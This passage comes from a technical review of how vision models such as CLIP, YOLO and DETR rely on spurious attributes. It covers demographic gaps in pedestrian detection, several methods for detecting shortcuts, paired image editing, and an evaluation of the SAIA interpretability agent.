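The overall V is hard to interpret, however. It is higher than the average for the five most affected occupations (0.336), so it can't be an average over occupations. It may come from pooling all the photographs, in which case much of it would reflect differences between the jobs of men and women in FACET. The results for single occupations are more informative. For doctors, V fell from 0.399 to 0.212.

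The results for age were different. Switching off the three heads selected for age lowered the overall V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and switching off the heads didn't improve recognition of the older guards. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or this way of ranking heads may work poorly for age. There was also less evidence to work with, as age differences were significant in only 7 occupations and there were photographs of only 29 older guards. Yasser and colleagues didn't look for heads that carry information about race.

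### Pedestrian detection by age, gender and skin tone

Studies of detectors have mostly measured disparities. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 older detectors on 589 pedestrians. The 24 best detectors all missed children more often than adults, by about 7 percentage points on average. The sample included only about 40 children, and they were the same for every detector, so the agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems.

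In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test with eight detectors, including YOLOX, a 2021 member of the YOLO family. They used 8,311 street photographs from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100k. Two people labelled the pedestrians by gender and age, and a third settled disagreements. The study included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. This gave 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, but only 591 of the age labels were for children. The 3,513 skin-tone labels all come from BDD100k. The table shows miss rates.

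| Pedestrians | YOLOX | Average of eight detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 12.64% | 23.75% |
| Children | 42.47% | 43.89% |
| Male | 9.78% | 20.32% |
| Female | 10.50% | 21.52% |
| Light skin | 5.21% | 30.15% |
| Dark skin | 3.80% | 29.71% |
| Male, at night | 9.99% | 33.20% |
| Female, at night | 14.53% | 36.57% |

Li and colleagues found that the proportion of children the detectors missed was 20.14 percentage points higher than that of adults (they write this as "20.14% higher"). The detectors missed children 85% more often than adults. The gap was larger for YOLOX, which missed children more than three times as often.

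The average differences for gender (1.19 points) and skin tone (0.44 points) weren't statistically significant. Three of the detectors, not including YOLOX, did differ significantly by skin tone, but they missed more people with light skin.

The gender gap appeared mainly at night. By day, the average miss rates for male and female pedestrians were within 0.1 points of each other. At night, all eight detectors missed female pedestrians more often than male ones, and the difference was significant for six detectors. YOLOX's miss rate at night was 4.54 points higher for female pedestrians.

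### Is it age or size?

Li and colleagues showed that children's bounding boxes were generally smaller than adults', and that missed pedestrians' boxes were smaller than those of detected pedestrians. But they didn't compare children with adults of the same height in the image, so it isn't clear how much of the detection gap between children and adults would remain if they had. They repeated the analysis after randomly removing up to 80% of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. That rules out the unequal numbers of children and adults as the cause, but not size, since removing adults at random leaves the average height of the rest about the same.

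Driving simulators allow a more direct test because researchers can change the pedestrian while keeping the streets and weather the same. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) did this with DETR, a transformer-based detector outside the YOLO family. In clear weather, recall differed by up to 9.45 points between body sizes and up to 4.71 points between genders. They concluded that gender and skin tone had little effect, but that the detector did worse on small bodies.

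The difference in the detector's confidence between small and large bodies disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. A close child fills many pixels, so this suggests that size in the image matters more than looking like a child. The result covers only pedestrians the detector found, not how many it missed. The test used only three simulated people for each gender or body size, and one for each skin tone.

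Pathiraja and colleagues also found that DETR generally did better on people with lighter skin across FACET as a whole. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR did better on people with darker skin by most measures, so differences between groups can depend on who else is in the picture.

### Pose, occlusion and clothing

Groups can also differ in pose and in what blocks them from view. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured how much pose and occlusion affect detection, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, but didn't compare genders, ages or races.

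At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the small general-purpose YOLOv12 missed 19.8% of the pedestrians. Its miss rate was 11.4 points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was about 33 points higher when an ankle was hidden, but only 5.6 points higher when the nose was hidden. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, and on average the eight detectors missed them more often than people seen from the front or back.

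To check whether size explained these gaps, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for pose changed by less than 1.5 points. People above that height can still differ in size, so this is a weaker control than comparing people of equal height.

Pose could easily explain a small difference between groups. Suppose 50% of women and 30% of men in a dataset stand with their legs together. With a miss rate 11.4 points higher for that pose, women's overall miss rate would be 2.3 points higher than men's even if the detector didn't respond to gender. That is about twice the average gender gap that Li and colleagues found.

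The gap for children is too large for this explanation alone. Even if every child stood with legs together and no adult did, a similar penalty in YOLOX would make its miss rate only 11.4 points higher for children than for adults. The actual gap is 29.8 points. Other poses may matter more, such as the kneeling and bending that YOLO11 handled poorly in the simulated construction scenes.

Clothing might partly explain the gender gap at night, when dark clothes are hard to see against a dark street. Li and colleagues didn't label clothing, so we can't tell from their data whether women wore darker clothes, stood in darker places or were further from the camera. A convincing test would change one of these factors at a time in the same night scene.

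### Newer YOLO models

The evidence on newer YOLO models is more limited. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports only slight differences in YOLO11's recall by perceived gender and ethnicity. *InsightBoard* (2026) presents a tool for monitoring fairness during training, and its case study again uses YOLOX and BDD100k. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) adds labels for sex, age and ethnicity to WIDER-FACE, a standard set of photographs for face detection. It uses ethnicity instead of skin tone partly because EU law protects racial or ethnic origin. The two are not interchangeable, since people of the same ethnicity can have different skin tones.

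### Labels based on appearance

All these comparisons depend on labels that a person or a model assigned by looking at pictures. The labels record how people appear, which may differ from their gender, age or ethnicity. Most of the studies use only "male" and "female". FACET also has a non-binary label, but it applies to only 55 of the photographs Yasser and colleagues used, too few for their statistical tests.

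The two annotators in the study by Li and colleagues agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But annotators can agree because they use the same visual signs. If they label distant pedestrians as children mainly because they look small, the label is partly a measure of size, which makes age and size even harder to separate.

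Labels can also be missing for the people who are hardest to see. In the pilot data for *InsightBoard*, skin tone was unknown in 64% of cases. In the data from Li and colleagues, about 4,000 pedestrians have an age label but apparently no gender label. Judging by their figures, YOLOX missed about 27% of these people, compared with 10% of those with a gender label. In the night part of EuroCity Persons, 39% of the pedestrians with an age label lack a gender label, so the actual gender gap at night could be larger or smaller than measured.

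## How can a reliance be found from images and errors?

The simplest way to look for a reliance is to compare a model's accuracy on images with and without some attribute. This requires a label for that attribute on every test image. Other methods require only a list of suspected attributes, and some require neither labels nor a list. Most of these methods can only suggest that a model relies on an attribute, so researchers have to confirm it by changing the attribute itself and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

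### Comparing groups

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right when an attribute is present and 60 of 100 when it is absent. The gap is 20 percentage points, but another sample of images would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}\approx0.063$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 8 to 32 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be modest or very large. Halving the interval's width would require four times as many images.

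Testing more attributes makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance. At the 5% significance level, 50 irrelevant attributes yield 2.5 false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 92% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here. The 20-point gap has a p-value of about 0.2%, so it would be significant if it were the only gap tested, but not as one of 50. Another solution is to retest the largest gaps on new images.

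Even a performance disparity that passes these tests does not prove a reliance, because the groups may differ in other ways, as children and adults do in size. Researchers can correct only for differences they have thought of and measured.

Group comparison can also miss a reliance if the attribute has no labels or if pooling the classes hides the effect. If water makes a model more accurate on waterbirds and less accurate on landbirds, the two effects can cancel out in the average over all birds. Worst-group accuracy avoids this cancellation, but it requires smaller groups.

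### OSCAR and cues that people can't see

In medical images, the attribute may have a label while its visual signs are unknown. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but clinicians generally can't point to the features that reveal it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, presented a method for such cases called OSCAR:

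1. Take the model under test and train two others for comparison. One learns the same task from data balanced by sex, and the other learns to predict sex.
2. For each model and test image, compute an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. Divide the map into regions and rank them by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images. Each model now has a single ranking of regions.
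4. Check whether the tested model's ranking resembles the sex model's, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict.

If $R_T$, $R_S$ and $R_B$ are the rankings of the tested, sex and balanced models, the last step computes a partial correlation:

$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}(e_T,e_S),\qquad e_T=R_T-\hat{R}_T(R_B),\quad e_S=R_S-\hat{R}_S(R_B)$$

The hats mark the values that a linear regression on $R_B$ predicts. A high $\rho$ means the tested model gives more weight than the balanced model does to regions that also help predict sex.

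Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models with known shortcuts. They trained networks to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using data in which the label was strongly linked to gender or sex. For the faces and X-rays, the training data had 4,975 images of each common combination of label and gender or sex, and 25 of each rare one. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers raised the share of rare combinations from 0.5% to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

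They also showed that finding an attribute inside a model doesn't prove that the model relies on it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the biased CelebA network with an AUC of 0.982 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The AUC was almost as high for the balanced network (0.972), although that network was much more accurate on its worst group.

A correlation between rankings isn't proof either. The researchers got more convincing evidence by reducing the weight of the regions that OSCAR linked to gender and increasing the weight of those linked to the task. This raised a biased CelebA network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly shifted maps left it at 21.1% on average. The causal evidence is weakest for chest X-rays, in which people can't see the cue. The same intervention raised one X-ray network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to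 30.3% and slightly lowered another's.

OSCAR requires roughly aligned images, such as cropped faces or X-rays taken from the same direction. That rules out most street scenes, where a car may appear anywhere. OSCAR can also miss a shortcut that affects only a small subset of images, because it takes the median over the whole dataset. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions often have similar values, so the test probably overstates how certain the results are.

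### SpurLens

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, replaced attribute labels with a list of suspects and an object detector. They tested chatbots that accept images rather than CLIP itself, though one of them, LLaVA, contains a CLIP image encoder. SpurLens works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear with the target, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further questions remove parts of the target and things that a detector can't locate, such as sunlight.
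2. OWLv2, a detector that finds objects by name, scores how clearly each suspected cue appears in each photograph of the target.
3. For each cue, the program selects the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. The chatbot answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for each photograph. The program compares the share of "yes" answers at the two ends of the ranking and keeps the cue with the largest gap.

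GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised objects in COCO photographs 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. But keeping the largest of many gaps creates the multiple-testing problem described above. Hosseini and colleagues measured the size of this problem by ranking the photographs at random 16 times and taking the largest gap. The table gives average gaps in percentage points. HardImageNet is a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong suspected cues.

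| Chatbot | COCO, SpurLens | COCO, largest of 16 random gaps | HardImageNet, SpurLens | HardImageNet, largest of 16 random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

On COCO, selection alone produces gaps more than half as large as those SpurLens found. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, it accounts for nearly all of the gap. The random gaps may understate the effect of selection, because SpurLens starts with 32 candidate cues per class and more than 16 may remain after filtering. Choosing the cue with half of the photographs and measuring its gap on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

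Hosseini and colleagues also had people label the cues by hand for 20 object-cue pairs. The resulting gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the automatic ones. This confirms that the detector ranks the photographs well, but not that the cue causes the gap, because a fire hydrant on a street may also be larger or less hidden than one in a warehouse.

Photographs without the target avoid that problem, because there is no object whose size or pose could explain an error. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported an object in 11.2% of such COCO photographs with the strongest cue and 1.4% of those without that cue. Some photographs might contain an object that COCO's annotators had missed, so the researchers left out three classes where this was common.

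SpurLens can miss any cue that GPT-4 doesn't suggest or that SpurLens filters out, including lighting. It also needs enough photographs both with and without the cue. A later section covers agents that suggest their own cues and revise them after each test.

### Words that recur in the errors

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2024) introduces B2T ("bias-to-text"), a method that starts with a model's errors instead of a list of suspected biases. It needs images with correct class labels but no attribute labels. A captioning model describes the images that the tested model got wrong, and a program extracts words that recur in the captions.

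Some of these words will be common in all the captions, so B2T checks whether each word fits the errors better than the correct answers. If $W$ contains the misclassified images of a class and $R$ the correctly classified ones, the score of a keyword $a$ is

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W}\cos(x,a)-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\cos(x,a)$$

where $\cos(x,a)$ is the cosine similarity of the image and the keyword according to CLIP. If the word "man" has an average similarity of 0.24 with the misclassified photographs of blonde people and 0.20 with the others, its score is 0.04, which makes it a suspect.

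B2T recovered the known shortcuts in two standard datasets. An ordinary classifier for blonde hair in CelebA was 94.9% accurate on average but 47.7% in its worst group, and B2T returned the keyword "man". For waterbirds, it returned "forest" and "bamboo". On ImageNet, it returned "flower" for images of ants on flowers that the classifier had mistaken for bees.

*Revisiting B2T* (El Kayouhi et al., 2025), an independent replication, broadly supports B2T. It confirmed that B2T can identify biases, extract the right keywords from captions of misclassified images and outperform other discovery methods. It only partly confirmed that adding the keywords to CLIP's class texts improves CLIP's answers, and it rejected the claim that B2T finds wrong labels in a dataset.

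The method can find only cues that a caption would mention. It does poorly on medical images, and it would probably miss a camera's colour cast or compression artefacts. It also relies on CLIP to score the keywords. If CLIP is the model under test, its mistakes about what an image shows could distort the scores.

### RaVL

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, looked for regions of images instead of words. They developed RaVL for CLIP-type models that someone has trained further on specialised data. Like B2T, it needs class labels but no attribute labels:

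1. Divide every test image into regions, compute an embedding for each region and cluster similar ones. One cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies.
2. For each cluster, take the misclassified images that contain one of its regions, keeping only classes for which the model is less accurate when such a region is present. In each image, find the region that best matches the wrong answer. The *influence score* is the share of images in which that region belongs to the cluster, taking the class with the highest share. Discard clusters that score below 0.25.
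3. Rank the remaining clusters by how much the model's accuracy differs between images with and without them.

For the last step, let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the accuracy on the $n_{\text{in}}$ images of class $y$ that contain the cluster, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the accuracy on the $n_{\text{out}}$ images that don't. The cluster's total gap is

$$G=\sum_y w_y\,|p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}|,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}$$

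The weight $w_y$ prevents a few photographs from dominating the ranking. Suppose the model recognises 50% of 40 moths on flowers and 90% of 160 moths elsewhere. The accuracy gap is 0.4 and the weight is also 0.4, so moths add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the total for flowers.

To test RaVL, Varma and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In pictures of digits or clothes, a red rectangle appeared mostly with one class. In COCO photographs, they linked pairs of attributes. They kept 654 tests in which the model had clearly learned the shortcut, which meant that the shortcut changed accuracy by at least 10 points both for the linked class and for another class. The table shows the share of RaVL's ten top-ranked regions that contained the planted cue. Spurious-Aware Detection is an earlier method that also compares accuracy with and without a feature.

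| Smallest effect of the shortcut on accuracy | Tests | Random ranking | Spurious-Aware Detection | RaVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 654 | 21.2% | 20.0% | 61.8% |
| 20 points | 369 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 76.2% |
| 30 points | 234 | 15.5% | 32.1% | 84.2% |
| 40 points | 168 | 12.5% | 42.0% | 91.1% |

The 191% improvement over the closest baseline in the abstract is relative to a random ranking, which none of the four competing methods beat on the full set of tests. The researchers also gave every method the correct boxes around the regions, which wouldn't be available in most real applications. Results also vary by domain. In 171 tests with COCO photographs and a CLIP ResNet-50, RaVL's share was 46.0%, compared with 40.9% without the influence score and 21.2% without the weights as well.

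Varma and colleagues then applied RaVL to existing models in which no shortcuts had been planted. CLIP ViT-B/16 recognised 79.4% of fast food restaurants when the image contained shop signs of the type RaVL found, and 31.2% when it didn't. This fits the evidence that CLIP reads text, but a sign is also a legitimate way to recognise a restaurant. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, is a more worrying case. It recognised an enlarged heart in 35.3% of the relevant chest X-rays when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible, and in 20.0% when they weren't.

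The researchers say that all 12 existing models they tested show evidence of spurious correlations because their gaps are above zero. However, the gap $G$ is a sum of absolute differences, so even a random split of the images would almost always give a value above zero. Comparing each model's gap with those from random splits would show whether it is larger than expected by chance.

RaVL can miss cues that don't occupy a particular region, such as overall brightness or the style of a photograph. Like B2T, it depends on the model's errors. If every butterfly in the test set is on a flower and no other insect is, the model may make no errors that expose its reliance on flowers.

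### Searching the dataset, or one patch at a time

The search for cues can also start before the model is trained. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They identified the numbers that differed most between classes, then varied one at a time to see how the reconstructed image changed. A person judged whether each change was relevant to the task.

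In all six datasets, including one with audio, the shortcut ranked among the top three numbers. The shortcuts included the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA and the patient's position in a set of COVID-19 X-rays. In a dataset of lemons, the method revealed that bad lemons tended to appear in close-ups, which apparently nobody had noticed. However, the method shows only that a shortcut is available, and a model trained on the data might not use it.

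Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, examined what a trained model uses in a single image. They removed one of its 196 patches at a time and measured how much the model's confidence fell. They then divided the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for those inside. A result above 1 suggests that the model relies on something other than the object. The method needs bounding boxes but no list of suspected cues. On ImageNet, it identified cues such as watermarks and background artefacts.

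Removing a patch, like blocking it in CCI, avoids the misleading shapes that a black mask can create.

The average drop per patch can still hide a reliance on a large background. Suppose removing each of 46 patches inside the box lowers confidence by 0.004, and removing each of 150 patches outside lowers it by 0.002. The ratio of the outside average to the inside average is only 0.5, but the drops add up to 0.30 outside the box and 0.18 inside. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that spans many patches, because the remaining patches still show it.

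### Editing one attribute

*Paired editing* can directly test whether a model relies on a suspected attribute. A researcher changes that attribute in an image, keeps everything else the same and compares the model's scores for the two versions. The tests of CLIP with handwritten notes and with edited pictures of workers, described earlier, both work this way.

Comparing each image with an edited copy gives stronger evidence than a gap between groups because both versions show the same object, with the same size, pose and lighting. If only the attribute changed, the attribute must have caused any change in the score. Pairing the images also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right before the edit and 60 after it, because 22 answers became wrong and 2 became right. The 95% interval for the drop is about 11 to 29 percentage points, compared with 8 to 32 for two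 separate groups of 100 images with the same scores.

Image-editing models often change more than the researcher intended. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that edits based on text instructions often affect unrelated attributes and heavily alter the background. Editing models can also learn correlations from their training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) presents an editing model designed to preserve correlations between features. If almost no women in a model's training data have beards, for example, adding a beard to a woman might also make her face look more masculine, so the edit would no longer test the effect of the beard alone.

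Researchers have several ways to check their edits:

- **Measure where the image changed.** *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that marks the area that should change, aligns the two images and counts the changed pixels inside and outside it. This can detect a redrawn background, but not an unwanted change within the marked area.
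- **Ask about the content.** *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a language model to write about five yes-or-no questions per edit, some about facts that should change and some about facts that shouldn't. A second model answers them from the edited image, and the pair passes only if every answer is right. Changes that none of the questions cover can still get through.
- **Check the other attributes with a classifier.** In *PRISM* (2025), which covers medical images, a classifier's answer changed for the edited attribute and stayed the same for the others. Its answers also barely changed when the editor reconstructed an image without altering it.

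The last check offers a way to separate the attribute's effect from the editor's. Suppose replacing the water behind a duck with grass lowers CLIP's probability for "duck" by 20 points, while replacing it with different water lowers it by 8. The editing process may account for those 8 points, leaving about 12 for the change from water to grass. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) similarly passes ordinary images through the same generator as the altered ones. Many of the altered images still failed inspection, partly because the generator seems biased towards familiar colours, shapes and arrangements. If the most unusual edits fail most often, the test will contain few of the images most likely to expose a shortcut.

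The same approach works for object detectors. *FACTOR* (2026) applies fixed transformations to an image's appearance and compares a detector's predictions for the same regions before and after. Fixed transformations avoid the unpredictable changes an image generator makes. But *FACTOR* applies them all to a single copy of the image, so a changed prediction shows that the detector is sensitive to the combination without showing which attribute mattered. Identifying the attribute would require a separate copy for each transformation.

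## Can an automated investigator find reliances nobody suspected?

An automated investigator can find reliances nobody named in advance, at least in models built to have them. Its findings about CLIP and YOLO are plausible, but they rest on few images and mostly concern attributes a person could have guessed.

The methods in the previous section suggest a reliance but leave the follow-up experiments to a researcher. An *interpretability agent* also runs those experiments. A language model proposes an attribute, makes images to test it and uses the results to choose the next test. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such agent, MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extended it into SAIA, which also tests its own conclusions. Because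 SAIA makes its own test images, it doesn't need a labelled dataset. *Classifier to Bias* (2025) notes that earlier methods for finding biases in image classifiers all needed labelled data for the task.

### How SAIA investigates a model

SAIA uses Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024 that accepts images. The user gives it a vision model and a target, such as "teddy bear". SAIA sees only the vision model's scores, and it investigates by writing short programs that call a set of tools:

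1. Find the ImageNet photographs that score highest for the target, and describe what they have in common.
2. Propose several attributes that could explain the high scores.
3. Generate images with and without each attribute, or edit one attribute in an existing image, and record the vision model's scores.
4. Revise the list and repeat the experiments until one explanation remains. State it in a sentence.
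5. Turn that conclusion into predictions. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include the target, but only the first ten include the attribute. An image generator draws them.
6. Compare the average scores of the two groups. If they are far enough apart, stop. If not, look for what the high-scoring images share, and go back to step 2.

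Li and colleagues allow at most ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. When it checked this on new images, the highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA changed its explanation to child interaction and started another round of tests. Classroom pictures often contain children, so the check could separate the setting from the interaction only if some images showed one without the other.

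The benchmark described below includes a teddy-bear detector built to favour young people. If the example used this detector, the revised explanation is close to correct.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues ran SAIA on a CLIP image encoder and on a YOLOv8 model trained for driving scenes. They then looked for real photographs with and without each attribute that SAIA had found. The table gives the average score for each group, which is the cosine similarity with a text such as "A picture of a scientist" for CLIP and the detection score for YOLOv8.

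| Model and target | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

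SAIA's check uses ten generated images per group, so each average for generated images probably comes from ten images. Li and colleagues don't say how many real photographs they used, and they give no confidence intervals or standard deviations. The table therefore shows how large the differences are but not how likely they are to be due to chance.

The differences for CLIP look small, but a few hundredths can change which of two texts it chooses. SAIA doesn't check whether this happens, because it measures an image's similarity to only one text. A classroom might raise the image's similarity to "A picture of a student" by the same amount, which would leave CLIP's choice between the two texts unchanged.

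It is also debatable whether the classroom is a shortcut. Little about a person's appearance reveals that they teach, so people would use the classroom as evidence too. The reliance would still cause errors if, for example, CLIP ranked scientists doing fieldwork too low in a search for photographs of scientists.

The crosswalk result is the largest. On real photographs, the average score is well above a typical confidence threshold of 0.25 with a crosswalk and well below it without one. But these are different photographs, and pedestrians at crosswalks may be closer to the camera or easier to see. SAIA also records only the highest score in each image, so images with more pedestrians tend to score higher. If each pedestrian independently had a 30% chance of scoring above 0.5, an image with five pedestrians would have an 83% chance of a score that high. Busy crosswalks could therefore produce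 higher scores even if the detector ignored the crosswalk. Pasting the same pedestrians onto streets with and without a crosswalk, as ContextShift does with other scenes, would be a better test.

The evidence on cyclists is weaker. The difference on generated images is only 0.03, which could easily be chance with ten images per group. The difference on real photographs is larger, but those cyclists may also differ in size or visibility. A weakness for some viewing angles wouldn't be a reliance on context, because the outline is part of the cyclist. It could still be dangerous if the detector does poorly on cyclists seen from the side, such as those crossing in front of a car.

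Li and colleagues say that nobody had documented these reliances before, but people could still have suspected them. Classrooms are an obvious cue to suspect for teachers, as are crosswalks for pedestrians. The researchers also instructed SAIA to consider settings, demographics, lighting, angle and scale, so even the result for cyclists falls into a category they had suggested.

### A benchmark with known answers

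Li and colleagues built 130 models with known reliances to measure how often SAIA is right. Each model combines an object detector, Grounding DINO, with a second model that checks for an attribute. The second model is SigLIP for most attributes and a face classifier for gender and age. The 130 models cover 18 kinds of reliance: five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state, two genders and two age groups.

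| Type of reliance | Example | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A bus detector that favours red buses | 25 |
| Material | A vase detector that favours ceramic vases | 6 |
| Setting | A bird detector that favours beaches | 33 |
| State | An umbrella detector that favours open umbrellas | 7 |
| Gender or age, following stereotypes | An apron detector that favours aprons worn by women | 30 |
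| Gender or age, reversed | An apron detector that favours aprons worn by men | 30 |

(The lists in the appendix add up to 131, one more than the stated total.)

If the attribute is missing, the model lowers its score by an amount that depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The paper's description of $\alpha$ contradicts itself. It says that the model multiplies the score by $\alpha$, and also that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger reliance. But multiplying by 0.9 would barely change the score. The formula that best fits the results is

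$$C(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present}\\(1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if the attribute is absent}\end{cases}$$

where $O(x)$ is the object detector's score for image $x$. If the detector doesn't find the object at all, the model returns a low random score. For a detector score of 0.8, a missing attribute lowers the result to 0.40 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and to 0.08 when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

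This formula is an inference from two results in the appendix. The models' accuracy falls as $\alpha$ rises, and SAIA finds the reliance more easily at $\alpha=0.9$ than at $\alpha=0.5$. Both results make sense only if a higher $\alpha$ means a larger reduction. However, one line in the same appendix describes $\alpha=1$ as "no discount", which would fit multiplying by $\alpha$ instead.

The benchmark can't show how often SAIA raises false alarms, because every model in it has a reliance. SAIA's instructions to reveal the classifier's biases also imply that there are some to find. Testing SAIA on models without a built-in reliance would show how often it reports one anyway.

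### How well did SAIA do?

The main measure is the *predictiveness score*. As in SAIA's own check, a language model uses the explanation to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The evaluation then labels the tested model's actual scores as high or low and counts how many labels match the predictions. If nine images in the first group score high and seven in the second score low, the predictiveness score is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Random guessing would average 50%.

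Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- **A MILAN-style method** describes what the highest-scoring images have in common, without running experiments.
- **A MAIA-style agent** has the same language model and tools as SAIA but doesn't check and revise its conclusion.
- **A group of ten MAIA-style agents** works independently, and the evaluation keeps the explanation with the highest predictiveness score.

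SAIA's average score rose over the rounds and ended above all three, for both strong and weak reliances. The comparison with ten agents is the most useful because it also allows several attempts and picks the best, so SAIA's advantage doesn't come just from more chances to pass the test.

In a second comparison, GPT-4 chose which of two explanations, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, was closer to the correct description of a model. For strong reliances, it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if the two were equally good. This could mean that SAIA's explanations are clearly better for a minority of models. For example, GPT-4 would choose SAIA's 60% of the time if the two were equally good for 80% of the models and SAIA's was clearly better for the rest.

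### Models that rely on two attributes

Li and colleagues also built ten models that each rely on two attributes. Five require both attributes, for example that a bench is wooden and on a beach. The other five give a full score if either attribute is present.

| Type of model | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed (AND) | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
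| Both attributes needed (AND) | MAIA | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Either attribute enough (OR) | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either attribute enough (OR) | MAIA | 0% | 40% | 60% |

With five models of each type, 80% means four models and 20% means one. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five is about 28% to 99%, so SAIA's actual success rate on AND models is very uncertain.

OR models are harder because changing one attribute may have no effect. For the bench detector, either wood or a beach is enough for a full score, so a wooden bench on a beach keeps its score if it becomes metal or moves to a park. The score falls only if both change. SAIA concluded that this detector preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, perhaps because such benches are often wooden. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA also tends to stop once it has found one attribute.

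Two reliances can also hide each other in a model that adds up evidence. Suppose the object's shape adds 3 points to a score, the background adds 2 and a nearby object adds 2, and the answer is right whenever the total is above zero. Making either the background or the nearby object misleading changes its +2 to −2 and lowers the total from 7 to 3. The answer changes only when both are misleading and the total falls to −1. Alavi (2026) shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* that a search only for changed answers can therefore stop too early. SAIA records scores, so it could detect the drop from 7 to 3.

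### When generated images share the same error

SAIA's experiments, its self-check and the predictiveness score all depend on generated images. If the image generator links two attributes, all three can support the same wrong conclusion.

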